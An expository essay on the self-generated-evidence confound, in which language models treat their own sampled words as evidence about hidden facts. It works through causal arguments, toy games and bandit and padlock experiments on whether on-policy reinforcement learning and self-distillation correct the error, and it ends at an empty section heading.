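# Whether on-policy reinforcement learning stops language models from treating their own outputs as evidence

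## How a model's own words can become false evidence

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 of them. Developers train the network on enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people, and adjust it until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually followed. To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to the predicted probabilities, which is called sampling. It then adds that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating the process for each new token. A setting called the temperature, which *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) includes in its formula for this loop, controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the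 program takes the most probable token every time.

From the second step on, a language model's input includes its own output. Training has taught the model to infer what people know from what they write. It may make the same inference from its own guesses, updating its beliefs about a hidden fact as if an informed author had written them. This error is called the self-generated-evidence confound. Researchers call the resulting state, in which the model continues as though it had observed something it never did, a self-delusion or an auto-suggestive delusion. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) argue that further training on a model's own outputs removes the error, and that the methods behind chat assistants often do this already. They demonstrated the fix in small games and left full-scale language models to future work.

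### The hidden author

Much of what shapes a text does not appear in it, such as the meal behind a restaurant review. Statisticians call this a latent variable, often written θ (theta). A model has no direct access to θ, so it has to estimate θ to predict well. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a clean case, in which a model trained on sequences that each came from a freshly generated artificial language. The model received only the tokens, so it had to infer the language from earlier tokens to predict the next one. The best possible predictor weights every candidate language by how well it explains the text so far, then uses those weights to average the candidates' predictions. The weights before any text arrives are the prior, and the weights afterwards are the posterior.

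Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, ran a similar experiment with authors in place of languages. The training set was a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 documents, each a list of ten statements by a single author. Some authors believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and some believed both, contradictions included. The documents were not labelled by author. A simple readout of the trained network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When the network generated its own documents, roughly a third fitted each type. These documents had no author, but the first few draws happened to fit one type, and the later predictions stayed consistent with it.

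Treating sampled words as evidence does no harm in a toy encyclopedia, and it keeps ordinary writing coherent. Andreas's other example is a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". If the program draws "sentient" as the next word, a good predictor must then infer what else a believer in sentient rutabagas would say. This becomes a problem when θ is a fact with a right answer and the text continues as if its author had known that answer.

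A model's "belief" about θ is shorthand for the posterior that its predictions imply. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds that trained networks can come close to exact Bayesian prediction in controlled tasks, but that no theorem extends this result to arbitrary natural-language prompts. The calculations below are therefore exact for an ideal predictor and only a guide to a real one.

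### Observations and actions

A person can easily see the difference between observed data and self-generated data, which a predictor misses. Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, imagine a statistician who fits a model to real data and then uses it to simulate more data. She would never add the simulated data to the real data and fit again, because the simulated data reflect only what she already believed about the source, plus some random numbers.

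Ortega and Braun's remedy uses Judea Pearl's causal notation. Conditioning on an action *a* means treating it as an observation, and so as evidence of whatever caused it. Intervening, written do(*a*), means treating the action as something one has set oneself, so it provides no evidence about its usual causes. Any effects of the intervention are still legitimate evidence.

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show why the choice matters with a game small enough to solve by hand. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of the expert's play, which include only the box opened and what was inside, not what the expert knew. Here θ is the position of the prize, and *a* is the box opened.

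When the model only watches the expert, its predictions are correct. Before the expert opens a box, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2 of holding the prize. After the expert opens box 1, the model predicts with probability 1 that the prize is there, because this expert never opens the wrong box.

Now let the model play. It does not know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random with probability 1/2 each, which is the best that anyone could do without further information. Suppose it picks box 1. If the pick then enters the calculation as an ordinary observation, Bayes' rule gives

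P(θ | *a*) = P(*a* | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(*a* | θ′) P(θ′) = 1 if θ = *a*, and 0 otherwise.

The sum runs over both possible positions of the prize. Whichever box the model has picked, it predicts with probability 1 that the prize is there, but half the time it finds the frog. The arithmetic is correct, but the term P(*a* | θ) describes an expert who looks at θ before choosing, and the model chose without seeing θ.

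Under an intervention the term drops out, because a choice made in ignorance of θ is equally likely wherever the prize is. The belief stays where it was, P(θ | do(*a*)) = P(θ) = 1/2, and the prediction for the contents of the box follows from it:

P(prize | do(*a*)) = Σ P(prize | θ, *a*) P(θ) = 1/2.

If the box turns out to hold the frog, a model that treated its choice as an intervention learns at once that the prize is in the other box. Conditioning on the choice instead gives the frog probability zero, so the formula for the posterior divides zero by zero. Ortega and colleagues write that one cannot learn from one's own actions, "but only from their effects".

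The problem does not arise in two variations of the game. If the model sees θ before it chooses, conditioning and intervening give the same predictions, because the action adds no information about θ. If opening a box determines where the prize will be, the model is right to be certain of the location once it has chosen. The closest parallel to this second case in writing is fiction, where a model that names a detective Maxwell makes that the detective's name. Self-delusion requires a fact that was fixed beforehand and that an informed author would have known but the model does not.

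### From boxes to sentences

Ortega and colleagues carry the argument over to language with a text of three words, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, and a model that has to predict the fourth. Let θ be whatever the people who write such texts know and the model does not. The prediction is an average over the possible values of θ, weighted by the posterior. If a person wrote all three words, the posterior is

P(θ | *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) ∝ P(θ) · P(*x*₁ | θ) · P(*x*₂ | θ, *x*₁) · P(*x*₃ | θ, *x*₁, *x*₂).

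The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Each word contributes one factor, which measures how likely an author who knew θ would have been to write that word at that point. Suppose now that a user typed the first and third words and the model itself produced the second. The correct posterior is

P(θ | *x*₁, do(*x*₂), *x*₃) ∝ P(θ) · P(*x*₁ | θ) · P(*x*₃ | θ, *x*₁, *x*₂).

The formula no longer has a factor for the model's own word, *x*₂. The factor for *x*₃ still conditions on that word, because what a user says next depends on what the user has just read, and the fourth word must still fit the sentence. Only the inference from the second word back to θ is removed. At temperature zero, the second word is a fixed function of the first, so it adds no information about θ. At higher temperatures, it also depends on a random number, but that number is independent of θ.

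Douglas and colleagues give the example of a user asking a model who wrote a research paper. The model is uncertain and happens to sample the name "Maxwell". Its input now contains a statement that Maxwell is the author, and in the training text, people who made such statements had usually seen the paper. The model may therefore infer that Maxwell is the author and build on the name in later sentences.

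Invented figures show how strong the effect can be. Suppose twenty names are equally plausible, and people who name a paper's author are right 95% of the time, with their mistakes spread evenly over the other nineteen names. Before it answers, the model gives Maxwell a probability of 5%. If it answers "Maxwell" and conditions on that answer as if a person had given it, the probability rises to 95%. If it treats the answer as an intervention, the probability stays at 5%. Conditioning adds spurious evidence that favours Maxwell over any other single name by 361 to 1, and real evidence for another name has to outweigh that ratio before the model favours that name. A hint from the user that would have been enough before the answer may not be enough after it.

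*Shaking the foundations* opens with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food assistant says that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The user says that the menu has tacos instead, and the assistant agrees. When the user asks again what is on the menu, the assistant says cheeseburgers. Ortega and colleagues attribute this to the assistant's first statement, which stays in the context and which the model treats as if someone who had read the menu had written it. The dialogue illustrates the theory but is not evidence for it, because a weak model could contradict itself for other reasons.

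### When the error matters

The size of the error depends on how much the rest of the text reveals about θ. If the user has pasted in the title page of the paper, the posterior is almost entirely on the right name before the model writes anything. The model will nearly always draw that name, and an extra factor in its favour barely changes the posterior. For this reason, Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many domains, but large where the observations are uninformative or ambiguous about θ and the model cannot collect more.

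The effect is negligible only on average, though. In the box example, if a mark on the lid makes it 99% certain that the prize is in box 1, the model picks box 1 in 99 games out of 100. Conditioning on that pick raises its probability for box 1 from 0.99 to 1, which hardly matters. In the remaining game it picks box 2 and then assigns box 2 a probability of 1, when the correct figure is 0.01. An informative context therefore makes full-blown delusions rare but not mild, and they still occur in long texts, which contain thousands of draws.

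A bigger model or a bigger training set does not help. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a stock trader who uses private information to buy before prices rise and sell before they fall. Every trade on record makes a profit. A model that has learned this record perfectly will predict a profit whatever trade it makes, but when it trades for itself, without the private information, it loses about half the time. More records of the same trader would show the same pattern. The model predicts its training data correctly, and it fails because those predictions are used to choose actions.

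An engineer also cannot remove the factor by hand, because nobody writes down the possible values of θ for ordinary text and the network never computes the posterior as a formula. It learns the final prediction directly from text written entirely by others, for which including the factor was always correct. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) describes this stage of training as passive because the model's outputs do not affect what it reads next, so it has no incentive to recognise them. A model would also need to distinguish its own words from the user's to drop the factor only for its own. Ortega and colleagues compare this ability to the copy of each movement command that the brain sends to its sensory system, which may be why people cannot tickle themselves.

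Dropping the factor is not always right, either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that share the world with others like themselves, such as several copies of one model. If a copy faces the same decision, a model's own choice is good evidence of what the copy will choose. The rule against learning from one's own output applies to facts that neither influenced that output nor share a cause with it, such as who wrote a paper the model has never come across.

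### Training after prediction

A model that has only learned to predict text is a base model, and developers train most models further before releasing them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a base model that is given a quiz question about the capital of Italy and may well respond with another quiz question, because quizzes usually continue that way. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the base model to imitate example answers written by people or by another model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces its own answers, and training rewards those that score well on a measure learned from people's preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also uses the model's own attempts, but a program checks the outcome, such as the final answer to a mathematics problem or whether code passes a set of tests. The *International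 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes RLVR as a method for tasks that require factual correctness. Sequences sampled from the model in training, or from a very recent version of it, are called on-policy data, where "policy" is the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes RLHF and RLVR as on-policy when they use freshly sampled outputs, and SFT as off-policy because its examples come from outside the model.

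In SFT, as in pretraining, each word of an example answer comes from an author who may have had information the model lacked, so the model can legitimately treat that word as evidence. On-policy data put the model's own guesses into the training text for the first time, along with a score for how they turned out. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model simply retrained on a web full of its own text will confirm its delusions, so any correction from on-policy training must come from the outside score rather than from the fresh samples alone.

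In the prize-or-frog game, a model with the delusion and a model without it choose boxes in the same way. They differ only in what they expect to find, so a reward for the choice alone cannot separate them. Their behaviour differs once they have further choices to make. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied learners that imitate a better-informed expert over many rounds. All of the learners began with a random pick. A learner that mistook its own past picks for the expert's could keep repeating the first one despite contrary feedback, a pattern known as latching, while a learner trained on-policy recovered from a bad start. They supported this result with a formal argument and a simulation with five levers.

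Whether on-policy training stops self-delusion in language models therefore depends on three questions. Does the trained model act correctly, abandoning a guess when the feedback goes against it? Are its probabilities correct, so that after guessing "Maxwell" it still gives the name the probability it had before the guess? Does either hold in situations its training didn't cover?

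## Why training on the model's own samples should remove the error

In the prize-or-frog game, a model trained on an expert's records expects a prize in whichever box it opens. Suppose the same model then plays thousands of games by itself and retrains on the records, which show the box it opened and what was inside. Because the model chose without knowing where the prize was, about half of the games end with a frog, and a model that fits these records will correctly expect the prize with probability 1/2. It learns this by ordinary prediction, without any instruction to treat its own actions differently.

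### The factor that cancels

The same thing happens in longer interactions, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let θ be a hidden fact that stays fixed throughout, *a*ᵢ the action at step *i*, *o*ᵢ the response from outside (a user's message, say, or the contents of a box) and *h*ᵢ everything visible just before the action. In the records of an expert who knows θ, the probability of θ together with a whole history *h* is

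P(θ, *h*) = P(θ) · ∏ P(*a*ᵢ | θ, *h*ᵢ) · P(*o*ᵢ | θ, *h*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ),

where ∏ is the product over all steps. When the model acts, it has only the visible history to go on. If π stands for the model's own action probabilities and M for probabilities in the records it produces, then

M(θ, *h*) = P(θ) · ∏ π(*a*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ) · P(*o*ᵢ | θ, *h*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ).

Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior by dividing it by its sum over all possible values of θ. The factors π(*a*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ) do not contain θ, so they are the same in every term of the sum and cancel:

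M(θ | *h*) ∝ P(θ) · ∏ P(*o*ᵢ | θ, *h*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ).

Treating every action as an intervention gives this same posterior, so conditioning and intervening give the same answer in the model's own records. A network that minimises its prediction error on those records therefore learns the correct conditional probabilities. The obstacle to removing the factor by hand was having to name θ and list its values, and this training requires neither.

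Swamy and colleagues set out the two posteriors as a pair of propositions. They write *s*ᵢ for the state that the learner sees at step *i*, T for the probability of the next state, and π_E for the expert's action probabilities. Proposition 4.1 gives the beliefs of an off-policy learner, which has trained only on the expert's records (with θ for their hidden context *c*):

p_off(θ, *h*) ∝ P(θ) · P(*s*₁) · ∏ π_E(*a*ᵢ | θ, *s*ᵢ) · T(*s*ᵢ₊₁ | *s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, θ).

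Proposition 4.2 gives the beliefs of an on-policy learner:

p_on(θ, *h*) ∝ P(θ) · P(*s*₁) · ∏ T(*s*ᵢ₊₁ | *s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, θ).

The two learners differ only in the term π_E(*a*ᵢ | θ, *s*ᵢ). Including it amounts to assuming that the expert chose every action so far and that the learner is only now taking over. Both learners pick their next action by averaging the expert's policy over their own beliefs about θ.

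Douglas and colleagues prove the one-step case for a model that retrains on its own actions, and they state what the trainer must supply. The trainer does not need to see θ, only to draw it afresh for each game, independently of what the model does, and record the true result. If θ never changed, the model would learn its value. The actions also have to be the model's own. If half of the prize-or-frog records came from the expert and were not labeled as such, the best prediction after any choice would be a prize with probability 3/4, which is wrong for both players.

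### One pull of a five-armed bandit

Ortega and colleagues consider an example where the expert and the feedback are both unreliable. It uses a bandit, a gambling machine with several levers, or arms, that pay out at different rates. This bandit has five arms, each equally likely to be the best. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best, but pulls it only with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1.

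Suppose a learner pulls arm 3 first and gets no reward. If it conditions on the pull as though the expert had made it, the weight for arm 3 is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03. The weight for each other arm is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015, or 0.06 for all four. Its belief that arm 3 is the best rises from 0.2 to 0.03/0.09, or 0.33, even though the arm gave no reward. If the learner instead treats the pull as its own intervention, the factors 0.6 and 0.1 drop out. The weights are then 0.05 for arm 3 and 0.60 for the other four together, and its belief in arm 3 falls to 0.05/0.65, or 0.08.

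| Belief that the pulled arm is best | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After a pull that pays nothing | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| After a pull that pays out | 0.82 | 0.43 |

Further failures do not help because the learner treats each pull as spurious evidence for the arm it chose. Under conditioning, each pull multiplies the odds of that arm against any other by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A payout then multiplies the odds by 3, and a failure divides them by 3. The odds therefore rise by a factor of 18 when the arm pays out and by a factor of 2 when it fails, so even repeated failures strengthen the learner's belief in the arm. The learner can become less confident in it only by happening to pull a different one.

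A less reliable expert would cause a smaller error. If the expert pulled the best arm with probability 1/3 and each of the others with probability 1/6, the spurious factor would be 2, and a failure would lower the odds, but by less than it should. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, calculated both policies for a range of such settings. Conditioning matched the expert's performance only where the expert's choices were noisier than the feedback. Much factual writing probably doesn't meet this condition, because people who state a fact usually know it, while readers often let a false statement pass without comment.

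Ortega and colleagues print three games of twenty pulls for each learner, with the best arm labelled 1. Under conditioning, the learner plays 34333 33333 33333 33333 in the first game and earns five rewards. It finds arm 1 only in the second game and settles on arm 2 in the third. Under intervention, the learner tries more arms early on and ends all three games mostly pulling arm 1, as in 54534 53323 11155 11111. But the repetitive runs are longer than the stated rules make likely. A learner that averages the expert's habits never gives an arm a probability above 0.6, so it would pull arm 3 eighteen times in a row at most about once in 10,000 attempts. The printed games are therefore better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

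### Why reward pushes the same way

RLHF and RLVR do not simply refit a model to its own records. They make actions more or less likely according to the reward that followed, usually with a method called the policy gradient. If *J* is the average reward, trainers estimate the change in the network's weights that raises it fastest as

∇*J* = E[ Σ *G*ᵢ · ∇ log π(*a*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ) ].

Here E is the average over samples, *G*ᵢ is the reward after step *i*, and ∇ log π(*a*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ) is the direction that makes action *a*ᵢ more likely after history *h*ᵢ.

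The real θ determines the rewards, whatever the model believes about it. Take all the samples that reach the same visible history *h* and continue with the same action *a*. Their average reward is

E[*G* | *h*, *a*] = Σ M(θ | *h*) · E[*G* | θ, *h*, *a*],

with the sum running over the values of θ. The weights M(θ | *h*) are the posterior in the model's own records, from which the action factors have cancelled. The update therefore favours whichever actions are best under the correct beliefs.

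Suppose a learner with the delusion pulls arm 3 in the bandit and the pull fails. The learner then assigns a probability of 0.42 to a second pull of arm 3 succeeding, and 0.33 to a pull of any other arm succeeding. Over many such games, the true success rates average 0.29 for arm 3 and 0.37 for the others. Samples that repeat arm 3 therefore get less reward on average than samples that switch, so training makes repetition less likely.

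The essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* argues that overconfident or underconfident agents earn less reward, so reinforcement learning encourages calibration in a way that imitation does not. For example, a model that imitates someone who knows more than it does will ask questions as rarely as that person did. The essay also notes that a common training penalty works against calibration. Trainers commonly penalize a model for moving away from the starting model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This penalizes correcting a false belief as much as any other change of the same size.

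In the bandit example, after the failed pull, the starting model pulls arm 3 again with probability 0.27 and each of the other arms with probability 0.18. If only the next pull counts, the best policy under a penalty of strength β for departing from the starting model multiplies each starting probability by e^(expected reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. At β = 0.5, this policy still favours the arm that just failed, and it favours the other arms only when β is below about 0.2. A strong penalty can therefore preserve part of the delusion even after training has converged.

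### Advice from an expert who knows θ

A trainer with access to an expert can correct the model without any reward. In what Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, the model predicts what the expert would do next, then samples an action from that prediction. The sampled action goes into the history, and the world responds to it. The expert, who can see θ, then reveals what it would have done at that point. The model's loss is −log of the probability it gave to the expert's action. The trainer then discards the expert's action so that it never enters the history.

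The histories in this scheme are the model's own, so the cancellation applies to them. For each history, the model minimises its average penalty by predicting the expert's behaviour averaged over the interventional posterior. After a failed pull of arm 3, the expert would choose arm 3 again in 14% of games and each other arm in 22%. A model trained to imitate the expert's own records would have learned 27% for arm 3 and 18% for each other arm. Ortega and colleagues combine this with factual teaching, which applies an ordinary prediction penalty to whatever the world does next.

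The procedure resembles DAgger (dataset aggregation), an older algorithm in which a learner acts, an expert labels the situations it reached with the right action, and the learner trains on the growing collection. Swamy and colleagues regard counterfactual teaching with the logarithmic penalty as equivalent to FORWARD, a related algorithm that is older still. But DAgger's inventors had a different purpose, which was to help learners whose small mistakes lead them into situations that the expert never recorded. Getting better at predicting the expert reduces that problem but not the confound, as the stock-trader example showed.

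Developers now use a similar procedure on language models. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher is the same model as the student but has the reference solution in its prompt. The student writes an answer without the solution. At each position in that answer, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. Like the player who sees θ before choosing, the teacher has already seen the solution, so the student's earlier guesses should not mislead it.

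Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, prove what a student can learn from such a teacher. Write *q* for the teacher's probabilities, *q̄* for their average over everything the student cannot see, given the text so far, and π for the student's probabilities. Then

E[KL(*q* ‖ π)] = E[KL(*q* ‖ *q̄*)] + E[KL(*q̄* ‖ π)].

The student does not affect the first term on the right, and the second is zero when π = *q̄*. The student therefore learns the teacher's average advice. Because the student wrote the text so far without seeing the solution, that average uses the posterior without the action factors, as in counterfactual teaching.

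A teacher's advice can be uninformative on average. Feng and colleagues construct tasks in which a teacher that has seen the student's complete answer always succeeds, yet its average advice at every token favors neither option. Perfect training then leaves the student unchanged, and with ten-token answers it succeeds once in 512 attempts. The prize-or-frog game has the same structure. The expert always names the right box, but averaged over both positions of the prize, its advice gives each box a probability of 1/2. The student learns those same probabilities, which is correct because it has no way to tell where the prize is.

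An informed teacher also never shows how to find things out. Suppose the player may look into a box before choosing, for a fee of a tenth of the prize. An expert who knows where the prize is never pays to look, so a student that learns the expert's average advice never pays either and earns an average of 0.5 of a prize per game. A student that learns from reward will discover that looking first earns 0.9. *VASPO* (2026) describes reward and an informed teacher as complementary signals because they assess the same student-written text in different ways.

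### What has to hold in training

Reward can correct a belief only if the reward depends on θ. If the trainer gave the same reward for either box, every action would have the same average return and the expected gradient would be zero. Feng and colleagues give the formula for group relative policy optimisation, a widely used training method that samples several answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. When all the answers receive the same reward, each gets a value of zero. A model that invents an author's name while summarising a paper therefore learns nothing from the mistake if the scorer checks only the rest of the summary.

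The model also has to reach the relevant situation during training. All of these methods weight a history by how often the model's own behaviour produces it. In the game with the marked lid, the model can practise recovering from a wrong pick only when it makes one, which is rare. The proofs do not constrain what the model does after histories that never occur. When a history does occur, it still matters whether the model can repair the damage. Swamy and colleagues show that the long-run gap in average reward between an on-policy learner and the expert is at most the learner's remaining error times a constant. This constant measures how much reward a mistake can lose even if the expert takes over afterwards. In the bandit this loss is small, because the learner can switch arms at the next pull. After an irreversible mistake, no later action affects the reward, so reward cannot correct what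 the model believes from then on.

A correct action does not guarantee a correct forecast. Asvin G. and Lindsey point out that post-training typically trains only the assistant's own outputs, not its predictions of what a user or tool will send back. A model could learn to switch arms after a failure and still predict, if asked to continue the record, that the failed arm was about to produce a reward. Ortega and colleagues suggest that training on actions alone might be enough for good behaviour, and that the prediction penalty is a useful addition. But correcting the model's beliefs depends on that penalty. A model that gives the prize a probability of 1 incurs an infinite penalty the first time it finds a frog.

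Throwing away failed attempts brings the confound back for these forecasts. If a trainer keeps only the prize-or-frog games that the model won, every remaining record shows a chosen box followed by a prize, just as in the expert's records. A model that learns from these records to predict a box's contents will again expect a prize whichever box it picks. Douglas and colleagues avoided this in their padlock game by keeping the failed attempts and labelling them as failures.

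### When a model's own notes are evidence

The cancellation assumes that the visible history contains everything that informed the action. This is true of a model that chooses each word from the text in front of it, as long as that text remains in place. Developers often remove some of it. They cut off the start of a long conversation, delete a model's private reasoning, or replace hours of an agent's work with a short summary. If *m* is the deleted material, the probability of an action given what remains visible is

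P(*a* | θ, *h*) = Σ π(*a* | *h*, *m*) · P(*m* | θ, *h*),

summed over the possible contents of *m*. When *m* carried information about θ, this factor depends on θ and does not cancel. The model's own words are then evidence, in the same way that a person's diary is evidence of a day the person has forgotten.

Suppose that, in the earlier example with twenty possible names, the model reads the paper's title page in 70% of sessions and guesses in the rest. The title page, if there was one, is then deleted from the context, leaving only the model's note that Maxwell is the author. The note is right with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.715, so the earlier figures of 5% for ignoring the note and 95% for trusting it like a person's statement are both wrong here. Training on the model's own samples teaches it the right figure if the same deletions occur in training, because the samples then contain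 notes based on the title page and guesses in their true proportions. A model trained only with complete histories would have learned to give its notes no weight as evidence, which is wrong when the title page has been deleted.

The confound can also arise when no fact is hidden, as *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* points out. A model that imitates people with better mental arithmetic will use a calculator too rarely, even though it sees the same problem they did. Similarly, a model that has worked out a long sum over many steps cannot redo it in a single step, so the written result gives it information it could not otherwise use. The model should trust that result to the extent that its arithmetic is reliable. The proof covers an ideal reasoner that extracts everything from its context at once, for which the written result would add nothing.

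### Data from other actors

The action factor cancels for any actor whose choices depend only on what the model can also see, so the actor need not be the model itself. In the prize-or-frog game, records from a random player or an older version of the model work as well as the model's own. Given the conditions above, training on on-policy data is therefore sufficient to remove the confound, but not necessary. Training on text from a larger model that knows more facts does not remove it, because that model's statements carry information about θ, just as an expert's do.

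Vuorio and colleagues based a training method on this freedom. An exploring agent that cannot see θ first acts in the environment, and they train an inference network to estimate θ from the results. The probabilities of the explorer's actions drop out of the training objective as a constant, so the network learns to rely on the feedback alone. They then use the network to estimate θ for each stored expert record, and train the imitator to copy the expert given that estimate. The method never queries the expert. Any explorer will do if it explores widely enough, but they used the imitator itself, partly because its data resemble what it will meet after training. Coverage is therefore the main advantage of on-policy data over other uninformed data, since a random player would almost never produce the long, specific histories that a language model creates for itself.

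Researchers disagree about whether a learner needs new interaction. Swamy and colleagues argue that it is necessary and sufficient to prevent latching. Ortega and colleagues explain why stored records are hard to use. Once the learner departs from the expert's recorded action, the rest of the record no longer applies, and another record that begins with the learner's action may come from a game with a different θ. But Vuorio and colleagues prove that expert records alone can suffice if there are infinitely many, each infinitely long, and the expert keeps trying every action in every situation. The learner can then measure the payout rates within each record and weight the records by feedback only, ignoring what the expert's choices imply about θ. The bandit expert tries every action, pulling each inferior arm a tenth of the time, but the prize-or-frog expert never opens the wrong box. Ordinary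 text is much closer to the prize-or-frog case.

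## Experiments in games and bandits

Swamy and colleagues used the five-armed bandit to map when latching occurs. One arm is correct in each game, and every pull returns a plus or a minus that is sometimes wrong. They varied how often the expert pulls a wrong arm and how often the feedback is wrong, ran 100 trials of 2,000 pulls, and checked whether the learner ended up making more mistakes than the expert. A program, not a neural network, calculated each learner's choices from one of the two posteriors, with or without the expert's action term, so the map shows the behavior each posterior leads to, not what training produces.

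The on-policy learner matched the expert everywhere except where the feedback was wrong exactly half the time and therefore useless to any learner. The off-policy learner succeeded in some regions and failed in others, with a sharp boundary between them. Where it failed, it picked an arm at random and was still pulling that arm after 2,000 rounds, so it was right in about one game in five.

A rough calculation shows why the threshold is sharp. Suppose the expert pulls a wrong arm 20% of the time. Each time an off-policy learner pulls an arm, it multiplies that arm's odds against any other by 0.8/0.05 = 16. If the feedback is wrong 5% of the time, the responses to a wrong arm divide those odds by about 14 per pull (a geometric average), so the learner grows ever more confident in its mistake. If the feedback is wrong 4% of the time, the responses divide the odds by about 19, and the learner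 eventually moves on. The calculation leaves out the random exploration that Swamy and colleagues added to every learner, which shifts the threshold somewhat in the learner's favour.

### Simulated robots

Swamy and colleagues also compared networks trained to control two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant. Each robot had to run at a target speed that changed from episode to episode and that the expert could see. In HalfCheetah, the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. In Ant, it had no information about the target for the first 200 steps and then saw it directly. The off-policy method was behavioural cloning, which fits a network to the expert's recorded actions, and the on-policy method was DAgger. Each method had one version that saw only the current state and another that saw the last five states and the four actions between them.

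Adding history made behavioural cloning worse on both robots, on average over four runs, although it should help, since several readings of "too fast" or "too slow" narrow down the target. Latching would have this effect, because the recent actions in the training records came from an expert who knew the target. DAgger showed no sharp decline, and it eventually predicted the expert's actions more accurately with history than without it.

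DAgger also received more expert labels than behavioural cloning. Both methods started with 25 demonstrations and had similar amounts of training, but DAgger then collected nine more batches of 20 or 25 runs, labelled with the expert's choices. Extra labels for the situations a learner reaches would improve almost any imitator, so the difference between the methods doesn't isolate the effect of the confound. Behavioural cloning did worse with history than without it, which is better evidence because both versions learned from the same demonstrations. But a runner's successive actions are alike, so a network may learn to repeat the last one without inferring anything about the target.

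The theorems in the same paper bound how far a learner's average reward can fall behind the expert's in a very long episode. Theorem 5.4 gives the on-policy bound described earlier, which is a constant times the learner's remaining error. A similar bound, without the constant, applies to learners that practise in the environment until their behaviour scores as well as the expert's under every reward function they consider. For an off-policy learner, the bound is the sum of its errors at every step, so early mistakes count however long the episode lasts.

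Theorem 5.5 states that the off-policy gap can be about as large as this bound. The proof uses a cliff problem in which the learner steps off with probability 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t* and earns nothing after a fall. Its error rate shrinks to zero, but its chance of surviving the first *t* steps is also only 1/(*t* + 1), so in the long run it loses nearly all the reward. (The paper's formula for the loss grows without limit, which an average of bounded rewards cannot do, but the failure is real.) Nothing is hidden in the cliff problem, so the theorem shows how much reward irreversible mistakes can lose. The case that off-policy learners misread their own actions rests on the posteriors and the bandit.

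These experiments test on-policy imitation rather than learning from reward. Even the reward-matching learners in Theorem 5.4 use the expert's behaviour as their standard, whereas RLHF and RLVR provide only a score. The difference matters in language models too. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports that training on a student's own samples can make reasoning models worse when the teacher has the full solution in its prompt, as happened with five models from the Qwen3 and OLMo families. In the same short-budget training setup, a larger teacher without privileged information improved the student, but adding such information reversed the gain. Students of informed teachers also did less of the deliberation that reasoning models rely on, which the paper calls fork suppression. This fits the earlier argument that an expert who knows the answer never demonstrates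 how to look for it.

### The padlock

Douglas and colleagues measured the false belief itself. In their padlock game, a player flips one of 15 switches per turn until all of them match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game and the last five change. The experts in the training records know the whole code, so they never need more than 15 flips. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can learn the ten fixed digits from these records. It also learns that once an expert flips one of the last five switches, that switch is correct.

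Douglas and colleagues then let the model play, labelled its failed attempts as failures and trained it on the results. Their delusion measure, the KL divergence between the model's predictions of whether the lock has opened and the true probabilities, fell from 1.3863 to 0.1773. The starting value is the natural logarithm of 4, which is the score for predicting with certainty that the lock is open when the true chance is one in four. If the true chance was one in four throughout, the final value corresponds to a prediction of about 53%, which is still about twice the true probability.

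The model's success rate at opening the lock hardly changed, rising from 16.3% to 17.1%. A player who set ten of the switches correctly and then flipped each of the five unknown ones once would try six of their 32 possible settings and open the lock in 18.8% of games. The fine-tuned model had learned that the lock was probably still shut, but it made little use of this and did no better than such a player.

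Fine-tuning therefore corrected the model's prediction more than its skill, as expected, since the training taught it to predict each attempt's outcome. Training for chat assistants usually omits such predictions, so the padlock result does not directly apply to it. The experiment does show that the correction takes little training once a model knows the game. It took 2,000 steps, the same number as the original training. A network trained for 4,000 steps on random play, without any expert records, opened the lock in only 0.05% of games.

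In a smaller version of the game, with three fixed and three unknown digits, the prediction error settled at a higher level in fine-tuning than in the original training, as it should. The expert's games are easier to predict than the model's own, and a model that no longer has the delusion should predict the outcomes of its games with less confidence.

### Expecting to play badly

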